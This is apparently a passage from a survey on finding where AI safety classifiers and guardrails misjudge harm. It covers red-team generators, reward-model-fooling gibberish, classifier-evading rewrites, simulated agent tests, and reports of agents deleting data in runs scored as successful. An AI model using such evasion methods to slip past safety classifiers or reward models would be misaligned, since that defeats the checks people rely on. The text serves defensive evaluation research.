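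Shihab and Afrin also searched for flaws in real models that score the steps of a mathematical solution. They sorted edits into a grid of five types by five sizes, and counted an edit only if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one and still raised the score. Against one model, padding a solution with plausible extra steps succeeded 44 times when the solution's score was the average over its steps, but only once when it was the score of the weakest step. They used an answer key to check whether each edited solution was wrong. Harm has no answer key, so the same search on harm verdicts would need people to make that check.

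### Reinforcement learning and the loss of variety

Prompting and archive search can use a generator as it is. Reinforcement learning changes the generator's parameters so that it writes high-scoring scenarios more often. With the gap as the reward, the objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\hat h(s) - q(s)\big] - \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

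where $\pi_\theta$ is the generator and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy from before training. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the generator has moved away from that copy. A larger $\kappa$ keeps its writing more natural and more varied, at the cost of a smaller average gap.

Perez and colleagues observed this trade-off between drawing offensive replies and varying the questions. With a weak penalty, their generator drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time, over ten times the rate of plain prompting. But 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", because it had converged on asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. A harm search with the same problem could produce thousands of candidate cases that amount to one discovery. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as varied as those written by paid workers and drew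 offensive replies about as often.

Generators trained with newer methods can still lose variety. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) alternately trained a generator and its target, and measured variety as the average embedding distance between attacks with the same goal. After 24 updates, the generator retained 61% to 63% of its original variety in all three runs, while its success rate against the original target had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two runs, variety rose well above its starting level before it fell. The experiment used only 26 test goals, and Tava decided when to stop after looking at interim results. It also had no comparison group with a reward for variety, so it doesn't test whether such a reward would prevent the loss.

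### Sampling in proportion to the reward

Without a penalty, the expected reward is highest when the generator always writes the single best scenario. A different objective is to write every scenario with a probability proportional to its reward. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, did this with generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. Bengio was one of the team. Their reward multiplies a factor for toxic replies by a factor for plausible text. With the gap in place of toxicity, it becomes

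$$R(s) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{\hat h(s) - q(s)}{\beta}\Big) \cdot p_{\text{ref}}(s)^{1/\gamma},$$

where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how strongly each factor counts. Suppose three equally plausible scenarios have gaps of 0.62, 0.55 and 0.20. A pure maximizer writes only the first. With $\beta = 0.1$, a proportional sampler writes them 66%, 33% and 1% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.5$ it writes them 43%, 38% and 19% of the time.

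To get these proportions, the generator learns to minimize

$$\big(\ln Z + \ln \pi_\theta(s) - \ln R(s)\big)^2 .$$

If this is zero for every scenario, then $\pi_\theta(s) = R(s)/Z$. The constant $Z$ is the sum of the rewards of all possible texts, which is infeasible to compute, so training has to estimate it along with $\theta$.

In theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has a similar solution, in which the generator's probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)\, e^{(\hat h(s) - q(s))/\kappa}$. In practice, the generator is trained mostly on its own latest output, so once it favors one kind of scenario, it has few others to train on. Lee and colleagues also trained on stored earlier prompts and on samples drawn with extra randomness.

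They compared the methods on several chatbots. Against one of them, Google's Gemma-2b-it, plain reinforcement learning reached a toxicity rate of 98%, but its prompts were almost identical and failed completely on nine of ten other chatbots. Reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus found no prompts that worked. The GFlowNet found varied prompts, but only 12% of them worked. The team then collected every prompt from the training run that passed a threshold on both factors, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the generator on them. After this second stage, which took little compute, 85% of the prompts worked on Gemma, and between 23% and 77% worked on each of the other ten.

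Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, removed the troublesome constant by comparing scenarios in pairs:

$$\Big(\ln \frac{\pi_\theta(s_1)}{\pi_\theta(s_2)} - \ln \frac{R(s_1)}{R(s_2)}\Big)^2 .$$

Since $Z$ is the same for both scenarios, it cancels. The method also ignores pairs with nearly equal rewards, where the difference may be noise. The team let each method write 1,024 prompts for a small chatbot and grouped the successful ones by similarity:

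| Method | Success rate | Distinct successes |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 92% | 3 |
| The same with a novelty bonus | 37% | 4 |
| Archive search (Rainbow Teaming) | 66% | 33 |
| GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

The first and last methods would have looked about equal on success rate alone. The developers of the winning method ran the comparison themselves, and their count of distinct prompts depends on how similar two prompts can be before they count as one. Another of their tests doesn't depend on that choice. After they trained the chatbot to refuse the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts, 23% of Stable-GFlowNet's prompts still worked. After they trained it to refuse Stable-GFlowNet's prompts, almost none of the ordinary GFlowNet's prompts worked.

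### Text that people cannot judge

Both GFlowNet teams included a plausibility factor. When Kwon and colleagues ran the search without one, it found no successful prompts. Their classifier gave some gibberish a toxicity score of 0.2 to 0.3, and the generator converged on this small but easily obtained reward.

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a generator to score highly on reward models, which predict how much people would like an answer. They deliberately removed the usual restraints by omitting the KL penalty and using a fixed substitution to turn every token the generator wrote into another, so the reward model received scrambled text. On a reward model that had ranked first on a public benchmark, the scrambled text scored 43.78 on average, while GPT-5's answers averaged 17.48. All 800 outputs scored higher than GPT-5's answer to the same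 prompt. Text scrambled with a second kind of substitution averaged 33.64.

Random tokens averaged −3.42 and never beat GPT-5, and the generator's scrambled output averaged −18.15 before training, so the reward model did not give nonsense high scores in general. Optimization used only the scores to find particular patterns that the reward model overrated. An unrestrained harm search could exploit a rating predictor in the same way. People who read such a text couldn't say whether the action is harmful, because the text describes no action. The target therefore has no $h(s)$ to disagree with, and we learn nothing about its verdicts from a large score.

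Too strong a restraint also harms the search by confining it to familiar text. When Kwon and colleagues multiplied the reward by the text's probability, they found 14 to 20 distinct successes, depending on the training method. Setting a minimum for the text's total log-probability gave 65 to 78 successes, but this rule penalizes long texts and rare words such as names. Their own rule, which rejects a text if the average likelihood of its least likely tokens falls below a threshold, gave 67 to 108. Averaging over all tokens, as in the heating example, avoids the problem with length, but a few nonsense words in a long scenario barely change the average.

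These rules all concern wording. For example, "The software cools the flats to −80 °C" is fluent English, but no heating system can do that. A search for realistic scenarios therefore needs a model or a person to check separately whether each situation could occur.

### How often a search reaches a new kind of harm

A generator can produce many different texts about the same few harms. In *Automated Adversarial Discovery for Safety Classifiers*, Lal, Lahoti and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure whether a search finds harms beyond those few. They targeted Perspective API, a free service that scores online comments for toxicity. Perspective API is closer to a guardrail than a chatbot is, because its output is a verdict on a text.

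The seeds came from CivilComments, a collection of forum comments that people had labeled with five types of toxicity. For each type, the team held that type out and drew 25 toxic comments that did not belong to it. Each method then rewrote these comments. An output was a success if Perspective classified it as non-toxic, and it was novel if it belonged to the held-out type. The team checked novelty by asking Google's language model PaLM 2 a yes-or-no question.

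The main comparison covers three methods. WordNet replaces words with synonyms from the thesaurus of the same name. Polyjuice uses the small language model GPT-2 to make controlled changes, such as adding a negation or swapping phrases. Discover-Adapt, the team's own method, prompts PaLM 2 to list kinds of toxicity found in forums and then to rewrite the seed toward one of them. Each entry below gives the percentages of outputs that were successful, novel, and both.

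| Held-out type | WordNet | Polyjuice | Discover-Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attack | 6.0 / 10.0 / 0.0 | 43.6 / 7.4 / 2.8 | 21.6 / 26.0 / 5.0 |
| Sexually explicit | 20.0 / 16.0 / 0.0 | 46.2 / 8.1 / 0.0 | 31.5 / 14.1 / 3.5 |
| Insult | 16.0 / 24.0 / 0.0 | 35.1 / 5.1 / 0.0 | 26.2 / 18.5 / 3.6 |
| Obscene | 18.0 / 34.0 / 2.0 | 47.8 / 13.8 / 0.8 | 32.4 / 17.6 / 1.2 |
| Threat | 12.0 / 18.0 / 0.0 | 48.6 / 13.2 / 5.4 | 21.6 / 14.0 / 2.6 |

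The best results for success and novelty together are 5.4% and 5.0%. If the two were unrelated, the share of rewrites achieving both would roughly equal the product of the separate shares, but it is lower in all fifteen combinations. This may be because Perspective more easily detects a rewrite with an obvious new type of toxicity.

For identity attacks, Lal and colleagues tested four more methods. Two further word-substitution methods fooled Perspective at most 8% of the time and never achieved both goals. Asking PaLM 2 directly for a rewrite that a toxicity filter would find harder to detect gave 48.2% success and 7.4% novelty, with 2.4% achieving both. Asking it to explain first why the comment was toxic gave the highest success rate, 57.2%, but only 3.8% novelty, and no output achieved both. The generator's success rate was higher when it kept closer to the seed's toxicity.

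These percentages are rough. Each is an average over repeated samples of 50 outputs, so 5% corresponds to two or three texts per sample, and the 5.0% for identity attacks has a standard deviation of 3.8 points. PaLM 2 identified toxicity types with 76% to 86% accuracy on balanced test samples. Because the rates of novelty are so low, its errors could raise or lower them considerably.

The success column is also accurate only if the rewrites it counts are still toxic. The team's definition of the task requires this, but they report no human re-rating of the rewrites. One of their examples of a failed rewrite only replaces a swear word with "insane". If Perspective clears that comment, it may be right. Some of the reported successes may therefore be label drift, in which the rewrite removed the harm. Labels on such material are unreliable even without a new rewrite. When people re-rated prompts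 from the safety dataset WildGuardMix for *Paved with True Intents* (2026), they reversed the harm label on 27.5% of them.

Later generators produce more varied successes, but their results are not directly comparable. Stable-GFlowNet produced 134 distinct successes from 1,024 prompts (13%), but two prompts count as distinct if their embeddings differ enough, even if both concern the same type of harm. The target was a chatbot with 1.5 billion parameters, and a classifier labeled the successes, so the labels need checking. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people reviewed chatbot replies that a model judge had flagged as harmful and found that about half the flags were false.

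*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes another way to find harm types that nobody has listed. The security company Sangfor uses this method for its own guardrail, starting from real conversations rather than a generator's ideas. The system selects conversations that are farther in meaning from the guardrail's training data than 99% of the training examples are from the rest of that data. Staff then decide whether a cluster of these conversations is a new type of harm, a harmless change in what users talk about, or noise. A language model writes further examples of a new type only after staff confirm it.

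## Searching over simulated situations and sequences of actions

Text generators usually write a finished scenario with one action. A guardrail for an AI agent has to judge actions in the middle of a run, where the harm often depends on earlier steps. Deleting a clinic's backup is routine while a second copy exists, but disastrous if the agent overwrote that copy ten steps earlier. An action's consequences may also appear only several steps later.

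The search then has to cover trajectories $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T)$, which alternate between states of the environment and actions. With 20 possible actions at each step, there are about ten trillion sequences of ten actions. Testers also need to find out which state each action leads to. Trying the actions on real systems could cause the harm they want to prevent, so they need a simulator.

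### Hypothetical behavior and human labels

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a search over simulated situations and sequences of actions, used to learn what a user wants from an agent. The agent maximizes a reward, a numerical score for each step, and a reward model learns to predict the score the user would give.

Common situations may not be enough to learn what a user values. In one example from the paper on the ReQueST method, a train is heading for a group of people, and the driver can divert it to another track. If the other track is empty or has more people on it, a driver who counts lives and a driver who refuses to actively cause harm make the same choice. They choose differently only if the other track has fewer people, but at least one. ReQueST constructs rare cases like this and asks the user about them.

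It starts with a generative model of trajectories, which in the simplest version learns from records of an agent acting at random:

$$p(\tau) \propto p(s_0) \cdot p(s_1 \mid s_0, a_0) \cdot p(s_2 \mid s_1, a_1) \cdots p(s_T \mid s_{T-1}, a_{T-1}).$$

The first factor describes plausible starting states, and the others describe plausible consequences of each action. An optimizer then constructs the trajectory that maximizes

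$$J(\tau) + \lambda \ln p(\tau),$$

where $J$ estimates how useful the user's labels would be and $\lambda$ determines how realistic the trajectory must be. There are four versions of $J$, and each produces its own trajectory. The last column gives a counterpart for harm verdicts, which Reddy and colleagues did not study.

| Criterion | Purpose | Counterpart for harm verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| High predicted reward | Find bad behavior that the model rates as good | Actions the target clears, to find false clearances |
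| Low predicted reward | Collect examples of unsafe behavior, which ordinary data may lack | Actions the target condemns, to find false alarms |
| Uncertainty | Find behavior on which several reward models disagree | Actions on which separately trained copies of the target disagree |
| Novelty | Find behavior unlike anything already labeled | Situations unlike those that people have rated |

The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. In the experiments, the reward model combined four networks trained on the same labels from different random starting parameters. The uncertainty criterion measures how far the networks' predictions are from their average. After each round, the networks retrain on all the labels, and the optimizer constructs new trajectories. The cycle continues until the user is satisfied with what the model has learned.

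All four criteria use only the reward model's own predictions, with no estimate of human judgment. The user labels everything the optimizer constructs, including trajectories on which the model is right. A tester with a stand-in judge could add the gap $\hat h - q$ as a fifth criterion and collect fewer labels on cases where the model and the human agree.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a square map and avoid a trap. It started in the corner far from the trap during training, but near the trap during testing. Methods that collected user labels only for states the agent visited in training never learned about the trap, and their agents failed in 75% of test runs. Reddy and colleagues' reward model recognized every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap. At first, the model wrongly predicted that moving past the goal toward the far corner was good. The search's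 first high-reward trajectories therefore ended in that corner, and the user corrected the mistake by labeling them neutral.

ReQueST also did better than these methods in a racing game and in recognizing handwritten digits absent from the training environment. In the racing game, the low-reward criterion mattered most, because ordinary driving data contain few examples of a car leaving the road. In the other two tasks, removing the uncertainty criterion reduced performance. In tests of navigation and digit recognition under the training conditions, ReQueST was no better than the simpler methods and sometimes worse.

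All the users in these experiments were programs that supplied labels automatically, so the results support the search method but provide no evidence that people could judge what it constructs. In the racing game, the search worked best when every state had to follow from the generative model. Less constrained trajectories looked less realistic, and Reddy and colleagues note that people may find them hard to interpret. They also doubt that users could meaningfully evaluate very long or complex behavior, such as a course of drug treatment.

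### Environments that reveal a faulty objective

Engineers often write a reward by hand, test it in a few environments and revise it when the agent misbehaves in a new one. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) proposes a method that chooses the next environment to test, so that engineers encounter failures during development.

The method treats the engineer's weights $\tilde w$ as evidence about the intended weights $w^*$, but only for the environments $M_1, \dots, M_n$ that the engineer has considered:

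$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, M_{1:n}) \propto \exp\Big[\beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} R_{w^*}(\xi_{\tilde w, M_i})\Big].$$

Here $\xi_{\tilde w, M_i}$ is the behavior that the written weights produce in environment $M_i$, and $R_{w^*}$ is its score under the intended reward. The parameter $\beta$ describes how reliably the engineer chooses good weights. Many intended rewards can explain the same choice of weights. On an open road, for example, a large and a small penalty for driving close to other cars produce the same behavior.

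Bayes' rule turns this formula into a probability distribution over the intended weights. The method then looks for the environment $M$ where the engineer's answer should reduce the uncertainty most:

$$f(M) = \mathbb{H}[w \mid D] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{H}[w \mid D, \text{answer on } M]\big].$$

$\mathbb{H}$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and $D$ is the evidence so far. The score is high if the remaining candidates for the intended reward would lead to different answers. A harm search could similarly train many rating predictors that all fit the existing human ratings, then ask people about situations where the predictors disagree.

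He and Dragan tested the method on a simulated car that had to change lanes among other vehicles and traffic cones. With simulated engineers, the method led to better rewards than random environments or the most crowded ones did. The car crashed in one of the proposed environments, a fairly empty road with two other vehicles.

In a second experiment, 14 robotics experts from the researchers' institution revised the reward over four rounds. The method again led to the fewest violations of seven rules, which covered events such as collisions and leaving the road. Some of the proposals that the experts rated as the clearest edge cases broke none of the rules, and in several of these the car narrowly avoided a collision. A search that counted only violations would have missed these cases.

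The method must plan the car's behavior for every candidate reward in every candidate environment. This is feasible for a simulated car with known equations of motion, but an agent that sends emails and edits databases has no comparable equations.

### A language model in place of the environment

ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a language model as the simulator. When the agent calls a tool, for instance to transfer money, GPT-4 writes a result the tool might return, and the agent then chooses its next action. An evaluator, also a language model, reads the run and flags harmful failures.

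Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) report in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* that ToolEmu covers 311 tools and 144 test cases. A test takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours in a real sandbox, an isolated computer system where an agent can't damage anything outside it. When people checked the failures ToolEmu had identified, they judged 68.8% to be real-world risks.

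Li and colleagues call the other 31.2% a false positive rate. It is the share of flags that people rejected, not the share of harmless runs that ToolEmu flagged. It also doesn't measure how many harmful runs the evaluator missed. A flag can be wrong because the evaluator misjudged the run or because the simulator produced something that would not have happened.

Testers can also instruct the simulator to create risky situations. *SafeAgent* (2025) uses an ordinary simulator and an adversarial one, which receives a description of the potential risk and must return results that are risky or could lead to harm. If the agent opens a file named "manuscript.txt", for example, the adversarial simulator has to put confidential data or biased statements in it. This finds threatening situations faster, but it also means the simulator determines outcomes that would otherwise be left to chance.

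Suppose an action causes harm in one case out of 50, and the target model correctly returns $q = 0.02$. If the search keeps only the simulated run in which harm occurs, and everyone who reads that run judges the outcome harmful, the gap appears to be 0.98 even though the target is right. To avoid this, testers can let the search choose the situation and the action, then simulate the consequences many times without steering them. They can then compare the target's verdict with the share of outcomes that are harmful.

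### Consequences that would not occur

Repeated simulation does not help if the simulator itself is wrong. Let $P(o \mid s, a)$ be the real probability of outcome $o$, $\hat P(o \mid s, a)$ the simulator's, and $h(o)$ the share of raters who call the outcome harmful. The resulting error in expected harm is at most

$$\Big|\sum_o \big(\hat P(o \mid s,a) - P(o \mid s,a)\big)\, h(o)\Big| \;\leq\; \tfrac12 \sum_o \big|\hat P(o \mid s,a) - P(o \mid s,a)\big| .$$

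If the simulator assigns 30% of the probability to the wrong outcomes, its estimate of harm can be off by up to 0.3. As with the errors of a stand-in judge, a search for large gaps favors the actions where this error is largest. Suppose real banking software blocks a duplicate payment, but the simulator lets it through. Raters would judge the simulated result harmful, and a target model that correctly expected the block would appear to have wrongly cleared the payment.

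*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately seven language models simulate tools. Each model received the current state of an environment, a tool call and the tool's program code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the state. The team compared each prediction with the result of running the code. When the call should have left the state unchanged, the models predicted the state correctly in 99% to 100% of cases. When the call should have changed the state, they predicted the whole new state correctly in only 10% to 23% of cases.

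When four of the models made wrong predictions on actions with at least three changes, their replies were still exactly right in 50% to 64% of cases, so people who read only the log would not notice the error. However, the test is strict. It counts a single incorrect timestamp as a failure, and many such errors have no bearing on harm. The models also answered without extended reasoning. On the other hand, each test covered only one step from a correct starting state, and errors can accumulate in a long simulation.

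Simulators can also leave out harms that would occur in reality. Li and colleagues found consistently higher rates of unsafe behavior in more realistic test environments than in less realistic ones for similar risks. The tests also differ in other ways, so realism may not be the only cause.

Replaying the candidate cases with real tools is a more reliable check. *OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni et al., 2025) ran agents in a sandbox with a real file system, command line and web browser, although language models still played the colleagues and customers. A script then checked the final state for specific harms, such as a deleted protected file, and GPT-4.1 judged the agent's log. In 6% to 15% of tasks, depending on the agent, the judge called the run safe but the script found harm. The judge often missed details in tasks about security and credentials.

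Similar overall rates can hide such disagreements. For Claude Sonnet 4, the judge and the scripts each reported unsafe behavior in 49% of the runs that reached a risky point, but this agent also had the highest share of tasks in which the judge missed a harm that the script found. The scripts also miss unsafe behavior, because they overlook failed attempts and detect only the harms they were written to find.

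### Agreement between automatic judges and people

Studies that compare automatic judges with people on whole runs give varied results. For *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of people decided whether agents had respected the stated limits on their authority and safety in 160 runs. They agreed on 128 runs (80.0%). GPT-5.4 matched an individual person's label 78.1% of the time, almost as often as another person did, but it gave a different answer on 19 of the 128 runs where both people agreed.

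Agreement was much higher in *LPS-Bench* (2026), where raters applied a safety criterion written for each case. Two people agreed on 97.2% of 216 runs, and the automatic judge matched them on 96.2% of the runs where they agreed. A specific criterion probably leaves less room for interpretation. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) similarly gives its judge a written description of the harmful actions for each task. A search for unexpected harms cannot rely on such criteria, because nobody can write one for a harm they have not anticipated.

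The rule for labeling borderline cases also affects which model appears to match human judgment better. In *AgentAuditor*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025) labeled the same 1,476 agent records under a strict and a lenient standard, which differed in how they treated ambiguous cases. GPT-4.1 was 78% accurate under the strict standard and 90% under the lenient one, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 83% accurate under the strict standard and 74% under the lenient one.

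Newer judges still make errors. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched human safety decisions on 89.7% of 300 runs. The reviewers inspected disagreements case by case, which may have moved some human labels toward the judge's.

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found far larger differences. For telecom calls, people gave scores for the safe handling of irreversible actions that were four to six times as high as the model judges' scores. One likely reason is that the judges did not consistently credit the agent for handing a high-risk action to a human, which was the safe choice.

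### Harmful steps in long logs

Human raters can also misjudge a run by overlooking a step. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) examined 2,518 runs of AI agents and found that the agents had deleted data or corrupted systems even in some runs scored as successful. A rater who mainly looks at the final result could call such a run harmless.

People find it easier to judge whether a run succeeded than to say where it went wrong. For *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), two annotators judged whether agents had completed their tasks, and they agreed on 89% to 99% of runs, depending on the agent. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), computer science students looked for the step that caused a run to fail. Two students chose the same step in only 40.3% of comparisons, and in 38.1% their choices were more than 20 steps apart. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators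 checked every step for errors, and their agreement was moderate (Fleiss' kappa of 0.54).

Agreement can be high when the question is easier. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), two people assigned the same set of error types to 97 of 100 runs, but they did not have to agree on which step caused the failure. All these studies concern failed tasks rather than harm. People can also disagree about the cause of a failure after reading every step, so the figures do not measure how often raters overlook a harmful action.

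Suppose everyone who notices a certain step would call the run harmful, but each rater has only a 40% chance of noticing it. A panel of five would then have a 68% chance of reaching a majority verdict of "harmless". A larger panel would make this mistake more likely, because the share of raters who answer "harmful" would settle near 40%. When the panel makes this mistake, a target model that correctly flags the step appears to raise a false alarm, while one that also misses it appears to agree with human judgment.

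A shorter log makes a harmful step easier to notice, but someone has to decide what to leave out. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a language model first marked the parts of a long log that might contain an error, and annotators then confirmed, corrected or rejected its suggestions. This saves reading time, but annotators may pay less attention to the parts the model did not mark. Testers can estimate this effect by including some runs with a known harmful step that the model did not mark, and counting how many raters find it.

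## People searching with the help of tools

A program that searches for disagreement needs a stand-in for human judgment. A person who writes the scenarios doesn't, because they can judge whether each new version still describes harm and see the target model's verdict within seconds. But the writer is a single rater who wants the model to be wrong, so other people still have to judge the results.

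### Redwood Research's injury classifier

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, built a guardrail for a story generator and hired people to defeat it (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, 2022). The generator read three sentences of fan fiction and wrote a fourth. A classifier estimated the probability that the fourth sentence introduced an injury, and the system discarded the sentence if that probability was too high. The team chose injuries because non-experts can recognize them fairly easily.

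The new sentence counts as injurious if, on the most natural reading, it introduces a new injury to a living person or animal, or reveals that a known injury is worse than it seemed. The injury must have begun by the end of the sentence and be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. Illness and death count too. Labelers could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure", and the classifier learned to treat "unsure" as "yes".

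The team trained the first classifier on 166,210 labeled snippets, each made up of three sentences and a continuation. They then attacked it in three rounds, adding the results to the training data after each.

In the first round, contractors wrote snippets on a web page that displayed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet if they believed it described an injury and its score was below 0.05. In the second round, the language model GPT-3 paraphrased these snippets, and the team kept the paraphrases that the classifier classified as safe.

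In the third round, contractors rewrote injurious snippets with the help of two tools. If they clicked on a word, the page listed plausible replacements from a language model, sorted by how much each would lower the score. The page also highlighted the words with the most influence on the score. With $q(s)$ for the score and $v_i$ for the embedding of word $i$, this influence, or saliency, is

$$\text{saliency}_i = \left\| \frac{\partial q(s)}{\partial v_i} \right\| .$$

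A high value means that a small change in the word's numerical representation would change the score a lot. Calculating the value requires access to the target model's internals, but a tester can rank replacement words using only the scores.

Ziegler and colleagues recorded one rewrite that took 23 minutes. In the original snippet, someone expects to search through a hundred bodies, and the model's harm score was 0.67. Suggested replacements lowered the score to 0.066. The writer then added a clause by hand, which raised it to 0.11, and further suggestions lowered it to 0.0059. Another manual edit raised it to 0.072, and the final version scored 0.002. A late version still contained the injury, in the phrase "a hundred mummified rotting bodies".

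### Search times and error rates

The team measured how long contractors needed per successful find, with and without the tools. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Classifier | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Before training on the finds | 20 min (16–24) | 13 min (12–14) |
| After training on the finds | 44 min (31–67) | 26 min (24–29) |

The tools made the search 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast. An earlier, informal trial with one contractor had suggested a tenfold gain, because the contractor found an example every 20 minutes with the replacement tool but one in three and a half hours without it.

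The team estimated that the first classifier let an injury through in about 3 of every 100,000 filtered outputs. At one minute per output, someone reading random outputs would need about 550 hours to find one, compared with 13 minutes for a contractor with tools. However, the contractors could write texts that the generator would hardly ever produce, so the failures they found do not represent those that users would encounter.

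Training the classifier on the examples people found doubled the time it took to find more, but did not measurably change its performance on ordinary text. The ordinary test set contained 2,447 injurious snippets, and every version of the classifier missed two or three of them. With so few errors, the test could not have detected a modest improvement. The thresholds were strict, at around 0.2%, so the classifiers rejected about a quarter of the harmless snippets.

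*Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (Ziegler, 2022) corrected the team's optimistic announcement of four months earlier, reporting that the training had neither reduced the random failure rate nor eliminated highly egregious failures. With the cutoff at 0.5, the classifier labeled more than 99% of held-out tool-assisted rewrites harmless, although people had labeled most of them injurious, so it had learned little about the injuries in them. Ziegler suspects that much of the apparent gain came from the classifier picking up on signs of the rewriting, which made it cautious about similar texts but no more reliable elsewhere.

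The models were small, and Ziegler thinks they could not learn much from about 6,000 examples. He thinks poor choices in training could also explain the result, so he doesn't consider it proof that the method fails.

### What other labelers confirmed

Other people labeled the contractors' first-round snippets and called only 46% of them injurious. More than half of the supposed errors were therefore unconfirmed, even though each writer had believed their snippet described an injury.

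The share was even lower for the GPT-3 paraphrases, at 21%, although the team had instructed GPT-3 to preserve any implication of injury. If the paraphrases drew evenly on the first-round snippets, more than half of those based on an injurious snippet no longer contained an injury. Keeping only the paraphrases that the classifier cleared made this label drift worse.

The share of injurious snippets then rose to 62% for the tool-assisted rewrites used in training and 84% for those in the final test. Some of this increase was real, since the contractors received feedback on their work and the share of clear "yes" labels rose from 40% to 70% during the third round.

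But the final figure also reflects a mistake that Ziegler and colleagues report in an appendix. Because of a miscommunication with the company that supplied the labels, labelers of the ordinary test set had no "unsure" option. To keep the two tests consistent, the team removed the option from the adversarial test too, and many borderline snippets became "yes". At the end of the third round, the labels were 70% "yes", 20% "unsure" and 10% "no". If labelers forced to choose called 14 of every 20 unsure snippets injurious, the share of "yes" labels would rise from 70% to 84% with no change in the texts.

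The examples people found also became more borderline as the classifier improved. In one, a woman shrugs and says that someone made "it" look easy yesterday, implying that this person cut a throat. Labelers disagreed on 0.4% of the ordinary test snippets but on 10.2% of the adversarial ones, so a tester also has to separate model errors from cases that people disagree about.

Ziegler attributes the borderline finds to the instructions. Contractors had to push the score as low as possible while keeping the text injurious, which amounts to

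$$\min_s \; q(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(s) > \tfrac12 .$$

This rewards a text that barely counts as an injury if it lowers the score further. The search objective for false clearances described earlier instead favors clear-cut harm, as would Ziegler's own suggestion to pay contractors for the most egregious injuries.

The contractors' finds gave a poor picture of the classifier's worst errors, because more blatant ones existed. A Redwood researcher using the same tools took about an hour to find a text that the classifier cleared although a character's heart explodes and he dies at once. After the paper appeared, a variant in which a character's eyes explode took 40 minutes to find, and the classifier gave it a score of 0.10%. Many contractors had also found a simple trick and repeated it. Ziegler recommends retraining the model much more often during the search, so that a trick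 soon stops working.

### Why the automatic adversary failed

Redwood also tried to train a language model to write the attacks. The team had no automatic way to tell whether a sentence described an injury, so they trained two classifiers on somewhat different data and rewarded the language model for sentences on which the two gave very different answers. This is similar to the search for controversial stimuli.

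The generator often produced text that one classifier wrongly flagged instead of text that the other wrongly cleared, and its output became less varied. Ziegler and colleagues did not investigate these problems further or collect rigorous measurements.

A likely reason for the false alarms is that they were much easier to find. At the strict thresholds, the ordinary test set contained about 25,000 false alarms but only two or three false clearances. Rewarding disagreement in either direction would therefore favor false alarms. A score that rewards only apparent false clearances reduces this problem.

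Ziegler and colleagues also had a reason to doubt the approach in principle. If a language model could identify injurious sentences more accurately than the classifier, the team could use that ability to build a better classifier. This is a good argument against relying on the generator to classify sentences, but a generator can help find the classifier's errors without being more accurate overall, just as relatively weak models exposed errors in strong ones in the sentence-pair experiments. Newer training methods also preserve more variety than the ones Redwood tried in 2022.

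### Hate speech and unsafe images

Whether a story contains an injury is a fairly narrow question. Two other projects had people look for failures in areas where the definition of harm is less settled.

For *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), 20 trained annotators tried to fool a hate-speech classifier. They wrote about 10,000 entries in each of four rounds, and the team retrained the classifier after each one. From the second round on, half the entries were small edits that reversed the correct label. Annotators wrote these edits without seeing the classifier's response. The classifier was wrong on 54.7% of entries in the first round and 27.7% in the last.

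*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a public competition in which participants looked for innocent-looking prompts that made image generators produce unsafe pictures. Participants were not trying to fool a safety classifier, but the team later ran classifiers on the 1,518 submitted prompt-image pairs and compared the results with the answers of five raters per pair. The raters judged the prompt unsafe and the classifier cleared it in 32.8% of cases, while the reverse happened in 8.6%. For images, the figures were 9.9% and 3.7%.

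The table gives false clearances as a share of the items people called harmful, and false alarms as a share of the items they called harmless, so that the two projects can be compared.

| Material | False clearances | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, first round | 49% | 65% |
| Hate speech, fourth round | 32% | 24% |
| Competition prompts | 69% | 16% |
| Competition images | 14% | 13% |

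None of these rates applies to ordinary use, because people selected the material for its difficulty. The hate-speech figures still show that false alarms fell more than false clearances. False clearances were at 30% in the second round and did not fall further, although the annotators were also becoming more skilled. Less explicit hate was the hardest to detect. Over the last three rounds, the classifiers were wrong on 55% of entries that praised hateful groups or acts and 46% of those with implicit hostility, but only 18% of threats.

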